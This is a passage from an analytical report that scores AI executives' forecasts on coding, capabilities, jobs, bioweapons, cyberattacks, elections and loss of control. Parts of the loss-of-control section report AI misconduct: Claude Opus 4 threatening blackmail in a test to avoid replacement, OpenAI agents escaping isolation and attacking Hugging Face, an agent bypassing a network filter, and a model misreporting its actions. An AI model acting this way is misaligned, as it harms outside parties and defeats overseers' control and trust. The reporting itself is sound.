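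Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, disputed this the same month in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Based on these remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff, it estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the company's merged code, meaning code that engineers have accepted into a shared codebase. The share would be closer to 90% if it included every useful script, even those that people run once and throw away. Redwood was less troubled by the missed deadline than by Amodei's failure to admit it, since he had an incentive to make both his forecast and AI progress look good.

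In a February 2026 interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that the forecast had come true "at least at some places". He also called it a "very weak criterion" and complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. The 2025 transcript supports his complaint, because he said then that programmers would still have plenty to do, but it doesn't help his case on the deadline.

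Anthropic's figures were inconsistent for months. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, as saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of code across the company. A spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90%. In June, Anthropic published a more careful measurement, which put Claude's share of the code merged in May 2026 at more than 80%, up from low single digits before February 2025. A footnote explains that company leaders' estimates of 90% or more also count scripts and experimental code. The figure for merged code may be slightly too low, because the tracking has gaps and people didn't write all of the remaining lines by hand.

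The share of Google's new code generated by AI also rose quickly, from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In April 2026 Google's chief executive put it at 75%, all of it approved by engineers, but did not define the measure further in *Cloud Next ‘26* (Pichai, 2026). This figure doesn't measure the code's quality. The following month, Google employees were sharing jokes on an internal message board about how badly AI writes code, 404 Media reported.

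| Meaning of "the code" | Best evidence | Delay after 10 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | Even Google had reached only 75% by 22 April 2026 | At least 7 months; over 14 if still unmet at the end of November 2026 |
| All code at Anthropic, including scripts | Amodei claimed 90% in October 2025; Anthropic repeated its leaders' estimate in June 2026 | About 1 month on Amodei's word, up to 9 on the later statement |
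| Merged code at Anthropic | More than 80% in May 2026 | About 8 months or more |

The forecast did not come true on time under any of these readings. Critics can call it badly wrong by counting all code, and Amodei can call it nearly right by counting scripts at his own company. Merged code is the fairest of the three measures because engineers have accepted it as worth keeping, but it covers only a company that builds the tool, which favours Amodei.

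Redwood Research interpreted Amodei's words as a probability of about 65% that AI would write 90% of code within six months. On that reading, his Brier score is 0.65², or 0.42, where lower is better. Someone who had said 30% would have scored 0.09. Redwood expected AI to reach 90% nine to fifteen months after the forecast, between December 2025 and June 2026. AI's share of merged code was above 80% in the fourteenth month, so Redwood may also have been slightly too optimistic.

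Some of the harshest verdicts on Amodei's forecast used figures too old to test it. A year later, AI Productivity judged it partly by Google's 25% figure, which predates the forecast. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science* in early 2026, used a program trained to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million contributions to GitHub, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. But the Complexity Science Hub, which led the research, dates that share to the end of 2024, which makes it a useful starting point for measuring later change.

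The blogger John Gruber marked Amodei's forecast in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he instead concluded that Amodei "wasn't exactly right", mainly because Amodei's remarks had been too facile.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work it does. Patel pointed out to Amodei that compilers, which translate a programmer's instructions into machine code, already write all the code that computers run. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March its research staff estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thought even that estimate was somewhat high.

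### Leaders who predicted too little

Krishna forecast that AI would write 20 to 30% of code, speaking at the South by Southwest festival in the same week that Amodei forecast 90%. When Amodei's deadline passed in autumn 2025, AI was writing about half of Google's new code, which was closer to Krishna's forecast. By April 2026 the share was 75%, which was closer to Amodei's. Krishna gave no date and may have been thinking of ordinary companies, where AI wrote less. Even so, a large software business that relied on his figure to plan for 2026 would have been badly unprepared.

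LeCun wrongly predicted a permanent limit on what text models could learn. He argued on a podcast in January 2022 that no text model, however large, could learn facts as obvious as what happens to an object when someone pushes the table under it, because nobody writes them down. OpenAI's chatbots were answering such questions correctly by early 2023. LeCun can reply that his example had been written down by then, and that models still handle the physical world badly, but that is a weaker claim than saying they could never learn such facts.

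### Better than almost all humans at almost all things

Amodei's broadest capability forecast, the one from Davos that Gizmodo reported, is still open, with a deadline of 31 December 2027. In March 2025, he made a narrower and less certain forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations. He was 70% or 80% confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields, and able to do any job a person can do remotely, would arrive in "two years, three years, maybe four". That same month, Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The company and its chief executive thus gave deadlines ranging from early 2027 to March 2029 for much the same capabilities.

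For computer work, the forecast looks much less far-fetched than it did when he made it. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 its best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, and METR, which measures how long a task AI can handle, put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. These figures are for a 50% success rate. In an Anthropic test, Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

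Models were less reliable at deciding what to do. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked Claude what it would have done instead. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

Even with newer models, it is still doubtful that AI is better than almost all humans at "almost all things." GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI withheld, misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor, and few employers would rate a model that does this above almost all human workers. If "almost all things" includes nursing and plumbing, the models of late 2026 fall far short. If it means remote work, they already beat most people at many well-defined tasks, but nobody has shown that they can take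 over most jobs that last for weeks.

Amodei has since made forecasts with earlier deadlines. Nolan reports that Amodei said at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, which would be by January 2027. A few weeks later he told Patel that this would take one or two years. He also gave a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

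### What public scorecards leave out

AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. On 4 September 2026 it listed 11 forecasts, five of which had been judged. Four were misses: Amodei on code, Musk on AI smarter than any human, Altman on agents, and Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists. The one hit was by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who runs no AI company. The three industry leaders, Amodei, Musk and Altman, therefore had no hits.

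Yudkowsky's hit also shows why counting hits and misses can mislead. He had bet the researcher Paul Christiano that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but he had only put the chance at "at least 16%", against Christiano's 8%. If his forecast is treated as 16%, his Brier score is 0.71, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. He deserves credit for being less wrong than Christiano, but he didn't predict that an AI would win gold.

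Three forecasts are too few to establish anyone's accuracy. A forecaster who is right half the time would miss three in a row one time in eight, and would get at most one out of five right almost 19% of the time. Each of the three forecasts also came from a different leader, so the total is very little evidence of any one leader's accuracy.

Selecting bold predictions biases the result further. For example, if a leader gets 32 of 40 cautious forecasts right and one of 10 bold ones, the full record is 33 out of 50, or 66%. A website that collects only the bold forecasts would report 10%.

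Amodei made a forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations that the Ledger doesn't include and that has attracted far less attention than his claim about code. He said that Anthropic's models "may" reach the company's third safety level that year, at which a model could help an unskilled person do work on weapons that normally needs a specialist's training. Two months later Anthropic applied the matching safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached this level. Anthropic was judging its own model, and "may" is vague, but the forecast's success was at least as great as the failure of the one about code.

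Keenable's larger collection has 44 statements by 30 people, but it includes only forecasts that failed, so it can't show how often anyone is right. Musk has six entries, and Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg have two each. Only two of the 44 statements were too pessimistic, but this doesn't show that leaders are generally too optimistic. People who expect rapid progress tend to name a year, while doubters often say "not soon" or "never", which leaves no deadline to miss. jessicata, whose graded forecasts for 2025 also mostly overestimated AI, warns that people who make striking short-term predictions are the ones who expect impressive progress.

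The State of AI Report, an annual review, avoids part of this problem by publishing roughly ten predictions each year and grading them all in the next edition. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. But its editors grade themselves, and they could have chosen easy questions. Without probabilities, readers can't tell whether 48% is impressive. A chief executive who did the same every January, with a probability for each prediction, would soon have a record that others could assess.

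### Late or wrong

Amodei predicted the change in coding too early, whereas LeCun was wrong about what text models could learn. The difference matters to anyone acting on a forecast. A university that took Amodei's claim to mean that programming would change completely within two years would have planned its courses well, but a company that took the date literally and reorganised its software teams for September 2025 would have moved too soon.

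There has to be a limit on how late a prediction can come true, though, or no prediction that something will happen could ever be wrong. One way to set the limit is to compare the actual wait with the predicted one. Amodei predicted a wait of at most six months for merged code at Anthropic, and it took at least fourteen, more than twice as long. In April 2019 Musk promised a million driverless Tesla taxis by the end of 2020, about 20 months away. Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, 74 months after the promise, and the cars still carried safety drivers. It is hard to count that forecast as merely late, because the wait was more than three and a half times what Musk predicted and Tesla still didn't have the million driverless taxis.

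These ratios are not a reliable way to correct other forecasts. Stretching Amodei's Davos forecast by the same factor as his coding forecast would move it from the end of 2027 to about the end of 2031, but one missed deadline is too little evidence for that. Short deadlines also inflate the ratio, since an eight-month delay more than doubles a six-month forecast but lengthens a three-year forecast by less than a quarter.

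## How accurate have leaders been about the harm AI does?

Forecasts about AI's harms are harder to check than forecasts about its capabilities, which can be tested in a laboratory. To confirm a harm forecast, someone has to measure damage in the outside world and show that AI caused it. Leaders also hedge harm forecasts more, so several verdicts in the table depend on how much weight a reader gives to words like "could" and "may".

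| Harm | Forecast | Deadline | Best evidence by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Amodei, May 2025: AI "could" wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | US unemployment of 4.2% in June 2026, with weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs | Not yet due; early evidence is against it |
| Biology | Amodei, July 2023: "substantial risk" that AI without safeguards could supply every missing step towards a biological weapon | July 2025 to July 2026 | A laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no significant help to novices | Not shown after two years, untested after three |
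| Cyberattacks | OpenAI, December 2025 and August 2026: its coming models could reach its "High" and then "Critical" levels | None | OpenAI declared both levels reached; British government tests show growing skill | Right, but mostly on OpenAI's own judgement |
| Elections | Altman, May 2023: AI persuasion and disinformation a major concern with an election coming | November 2024 | Studies found no measurable effect on results | Not borne out in 2024 |
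| Loss of control | Amodei, July 2023: people "may" find autonomous systems increasingly hard to control | None | OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company in July 2026 | Right about unsanctioned action |

### The GPT-2 warning

AI companies were predicting harm from AI well before ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text, and declined to release the full version. *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the announcement, warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, helped develop the model. Newspapers reported that the AI was too dangerous to release, a stronger claim than any in the announcement.

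OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its caution explains little of this, because two Brown University graduates had already published their own copy in August, using about $50,000 of cloud computing. Anyone has also been able to download the original since its release, and no known wave of fraud or propaganda has followed.

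OpenAI's 2019 warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, but it was more accurate about how people would try to misuse later models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that groups in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its newer systems in covert propaganda campaigns, though the campaigns had reached few real people. Readers of the 2019 headlines would have expected far more damage.

### Jobs

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrases Amodei as saying in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years. It quotes him directly on a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and 20% of people have no job, which it describes as "one very possible scenario" in his mind. He gave no probability, and the five years end in May 2030.

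Some of the best evidence so far against Amodei's forecast comes from his own company. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath — yet*, reports that unemployment stood at 4.2% in June, about where it had been when Amodei spoke. McCrory also found that unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate had not worsened relative to that of less exposed workers. He did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year, a forecast that readers can check in July 2027.

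Young people are the exception. McCrory acknowledged that employers had become slower to hire them in exposed occupations. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. AI may not explain the whole gap. A Brookings review of labour research describes work showing that job advertisements in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and that timing fits rising interest rates better than it fits AI.

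Layoff counts are a poor substitute for these comparisons. Technology companies cut more than 115,000 jobs in 2026 by late May, close to the 124,000 they cut in all of 2025, according to *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies* (Rogelberg, 2026). Some employers blamed AI, but others were cutting staff to pay for it. By comparison, a rise in US unemployment from 4.2% to 10% would put roughly ten million more people out of work. Rogelberg also cites the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, which found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stay unemployed.

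There is still time for the forecast to come true. US unemployment rose from 4.4% to 10% between May 2007 and October 2009, so an increase of this size can happen in less time than Amodei has left. A financial crisis caused that rise, and something other than AI could cause another, so 10% unemployment in 2029 would not by itself prove him right. How much the first 18 months count against him depends on whether the losses were supposed to come suddenly or gradually. Axios described employers replacing workers "almost overnight" once they saw the savings, and in that case 18 months with few signs of job losses proves little. If the losses were supposed to build up gradually, McCrory's comparison should already show more of them.

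#### What Altman got wrong

In May 2026, Altman said his company had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". He told an Australian banking conference that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that he was delighted to be wrong. Thubron's *Sam Altman is "delighted" his AI jobs apocalypse prediction was wrong* also quotes him as saying that the risk "still may" materialise.

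His earlier public statements were milder than the word "apocalypse" suggests. In 2025 he said on his brother's podcast that many jobs would go away, but also that people had always been good at finding new things to do. Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot* traces his gloomier views back to a 2014 warning about "a new idle class" and a 2021 prediction that the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero. None of these statements included a number and a deadline, so nobody could have scored them as misses if he hadn't volunteered the admission. He deserves some credit for that, especially compared with Amodei, who defended his forecast about code.

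Amodei changed his emphasis in the same month. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because coal power became cheaper. But when each worker produces ten times as much, employment holds steady only if customers want ten times as much. If they want three times as much, 70% of the jobs disappear. Nobody knows how much demand for legal or accounting work would grow, and Amodei's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios differ mainly on this point.

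#### Better evidence or better business?

David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered two explanations for the change of tone among technology executives. They may have noticed that the labour market wasn't changing as fast as they had expected, or realised that predicting economic ruin from their own product was "simply bad business". His remarks appear in *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times.

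The change in tone came at a convenient time for both companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and public opinion had turned against AI. Fortune (2026) also questioned whether Amodei had updated his view or dropped the old one because it had become a liability. Altman said his change of mind came partly from an experiment in which he let AI answer his messages, then went back to answering some of them himself. That is weak evidence for revising a forecast about the whole economy.

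But executives with no AI to sell also came to expect fewer job losses. In a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who expected AI investment to bring significant staff cuts fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. Most of them had probably learned from using the technology. Amodei's optimism had also faded by June, when he wrote that significant and enduring job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and asked governments to consider wage insurance and a universal basic income. An executive who only wanted to calm investors would have kept quiet, so Autor's business explanation fits Altman better than it fits Amodei.

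Huang has consistently said that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, and he has never had to revise that forecast. Fortune (2025) described his view as the opposite of Amodei's in the summer of 2025. National figures have so far fit Huang's forecast better, but he set no date either, and the forecast has fit less well for 23-year-olds looking for customer support jobs.

### Biological weapons

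Amodei's warning about biology is the most precisely worded of these forecasts. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could already supply some of the specialist knowledge a biological attacker would lack, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI would supply all the missing pieces, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He was predicting what AI could do for an attacker, and did not say that an attack would follow. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted in 2026 that nobody had yet carried out a real AI-enabled attack.

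The strongest test of the forecast took place about two years after the testimony. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus. They received only safety training and four hours of instruction in using a chatbot. The models ran without their usual filters for dangerous requests, so the trial came fairly close to the situation without guardrails that Amodei had described.

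Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. On the separate task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through the steps before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

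Like Amodei, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) expected more. They had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish.

#### Why the trial leaves 2026 open

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. They also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

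*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. On one task, many participants failed before laboratory skill mattered, because they had chosen the wrong materials or method, often after bad advice. Only 29 of the 77 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. That is a good reason to expect newer models to help more, but it doesn't show how much more. The 41% success rate among participants with a workable plan doesn't show how the others would have done with better advice, because those with a workable plan may also have been more capable in the laboratory.

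Computer-based tests show much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked with several models on eight sets of questions. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate as people using only the internet. This is compatible with the laboratory result, because answering a question about an experiment doesn't require the manual skill to carry it out.

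Even on a written test, people using AI can score lower than the models do alone. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with AI scored 28% on a test of troubleshooting in virology, while the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. A model that needs less skilful questioning could narrow the gap between novices with AI and models alone without knowing any more biology.

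Nobody has published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a small trial of novices that compared the developer Reflection's new Beam model with an older rival, Kimi K3, but the trial was a planning exercise without laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, both of which a real attacker would have to obtain. A future trial that did the same could overstate the risk.

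#### Companies that mark their own forecasts

In June 2025 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, predicted that some successors of the company's o3 model would reach "High" biological capability on its own scale, meaning they could give novices meaningful help towards a known biological threat (Axios, *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). The forecast seemed to come true within a month, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High. But the company said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way, and that the classification was a precaution.

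OpenAI made the prediction, defined the threshold and decided when a model had crossed it. Anthropic did the same with the safety level it applied to Claude Opus 4. Both companies based their decisions on being unable to rule a danger out, which is a much easier standard to meet than showing that the danger exists. The trial doesn't refute them on that standard, because its range of uncertainty still includes a 2.6-fold benefit to novices. But given the trial's results, the launch of ChatGPT agent isn't proof that OpenAI had forecast a real increase in danger.

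In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Amodei's testimony was about AI enabling more people to carry out an attack. Evidence that a model helps well-resourced actors supports part of his concern, but not the part that most alarmed senators.

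### Cyberattacks

In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025), OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the level of cybersecurity capability it calls High. A model at that level can, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI had some evidence for this concern, as its models' success rate on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with a newer model in November. Eight weeks after the warning, it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High, again as a precaution.

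The next warning gave even less notice. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* declared that the model had reached that level. OpenAI already had the model when it gave its warning, which was therefore closer to an early announcement than to a forecast. The warning was still useful because it gave defenders time to prepare.

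Outside testing supports the direction of these claims. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, without being asked and against simulated targets outside the scope of its task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). That is a large increase in a dangerous behaviour, but the tests didn't measure whether Astra meets OpenAI's Critical threshold, which concerns well-defended real-world systems.

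Thresholds describe what a model could do, not how much damage attackers have done, so Amodei's 2023 testimony is the better forecast to check for damage. He was concerned that within two to three years people could misuse AI "on a grand scale" in cybersecurity and other fields. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers got into a small number of them, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work. This happened within Amodei's window and broadly in the way he had feared, though thirty targets is small for "a grand scale". Anthropic was again the source of both the forecast and most of the evidence.

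### Elections

Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that one of his "areas of greatest concern" was the ability of AI models to manipulate and persuade people, including through one-to-one disinformation. He pointed to the election due the following year. In August he wrote that he was nervous about AI's effect on elections, "at least until everyone gets used to it". He never said how likely or how large an effect would be.

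People did try to use AI to influence elections in 2024. That January, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. But Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 AI fakes that had spread widely during that year's British, French and European Parliament elections. Their final report on the year, *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election, but added that researchers lacked the data to be sure.

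In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University found no intention to deceive in half of the deepfakes, which included campaign material and satire. They argued that someone could have made similarly misleading versions of the other half cheaply without AI. Political lies were already plentiful and people's attention was limited, so a new way of producing lies added little.

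Safeguards may have helped. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of candidates in the month before the American election. But other image generators were freely available, and they didn't produce the flood of effective fakes that many people had expected either.

Altman may have been early about personal persuasion, the part of his concern that most 2024 studies didn't examine. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Hause Lin et al., 2025) describes an experiment during the 2024 campaign in which Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the presidential candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. However, participants had agreed to have the conversation, which few undecided voters will do for a campaign.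 The 2024 elections are therefore evidence against Altman's timing, but they don't settle whether he was right about the danger.

### Unsanctioned action and loss of control

In his 2023 testimony, Amodei listed loss of control among the long-term risks but gave no date. He wrote that "we may face increasing challenges in controlling them" as systems gained autonomy and the ability to act on the outside world, and he asked for tests of whether autonomous systems could escape control. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional test, had threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Altman told the TED conference that spring that mistakes would matter much more once agents could click around people's computers. Both men anticipated the general problem, but neither described anything like the events that followed.

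In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that it believed it had isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the program scoring their test worked. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

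This attack strongly supports forecasts that agents would take harmful actions nobody had asked for. Many agents cooperated against a real company, and OpenAI took a week to notice its part in the attack. Anthropic's models had also breached outside organisations during tests, so the problem was not unique to OpenAI.

The July incident is much weaker support for a catastrophe forecast. The agents were trying to understand a test better, in an exercise where hacking was their assigned task, and people stopped them once they knew what was happening. A catastrophe would require agents to keep going while people with every reason to stop them tried and failed, and the incident didn't show whether that could happen. People who expect disaster would have predicted accidents of this kind, but so would people who expect companies to learn from accidents and repair their systems, as airlines did,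 so the incident gives little reason to favor either view.

#### Reassurances that proved wrong

LeCun, then still at Meta, told the BBC in June 2023 that if people realised an AI system wasn't safe, they wouldn't build it. He was talking about superhuman AI, but his argument assumes that developers will recognise the danger in time. OpenAI learned how its agents would behave only after it had built them and they had attacked someone. In November 2025, LeCun dismissed Anthropic's report of the hacking campaign as an attempt to scare people with "dubious studies" and get open-source AI regulated out of existence. The July attack shows that agents can carry out much of a serious intrusion themselves, which critics of the report had found far-fetched, though it doesn't show that the report was accurate.

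OpenAI also overestimated how well its new controls would work. On 28 August 2026 it restarted its largest planned training run, having strengthened its controls after the attack. On 20 September another agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The following month, Huang said that AI is "completely in our control". His claim was already false if he meant that the systems stay where their developers confine them, but nothing so far has disproved it if he meant that people can still switch them off.

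## How have other forecasters done on the same subjects?

Company leaders have mostly expected new capabilities too early, and their forecasts of harm have a mixed record. Whether this makes them poor forecasters depends on how other people did over the same years. Since 2022, researchers, economists, superforecasters and enthusiasts have put numbers and dates on AI progress, and some of their forecasts can now be checked. Most of them underestimated how well AI would do on tests of its abilities.

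### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They had incentives both to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

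Neither group was more accurate than the other overall. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate types of participant were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. That is about the gap between an average forecaster and one at the 57th percentile, and it could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

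However, individual participants did not beat two formulas that anyone could have applied, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which favoured the formulas. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

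On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what then happened.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
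| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. But all four results came from the same surge in language models, so they are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

The experts' better score on AI may reflect general optimism about technology as much as knowledge. Experts also expected more than superforecasters from green technology, where their optimism made them less accurate. The median expert predicted that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters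 expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Insiders who expect a lot from their own field will score well when it speeds up and badly when it stalls. The same could be true of AI company leaders, whose best-known forecasts come from a period of unusually fast progress.

Even within AI, forecasters have erred in both directions. An Open Philanthropy analysis of a prize tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, found that participants underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

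### A standing panel of experts

In June 2025 the same institute began a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose questions mostly have deadlines and clear criteria. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

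The industry members did not stand out from the other experts, as they should have if working in the AI industry made people expect faster progress. The institute made 408 comparisons between types of expert on questions about AI progress, and 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. This is weak evidence about staff at the leading companies, because only 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. It is even weaker evidence about chief executives, who have different incentives and reached their positions partly by betting on rapid progress.

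Murphy and colleagues write that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Amodei had said that unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years, whereas the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. That is less than the 6.8% growth that past trends would suggest, so the experts allowed for some job losses.

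They also expected AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May of that year. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. Superforecasters said 2047. The institute counts an AI system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This demanding definition may explain some of the gap between 2050 and Altman's deadline of January 2029.

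### Forecasts that events overtook

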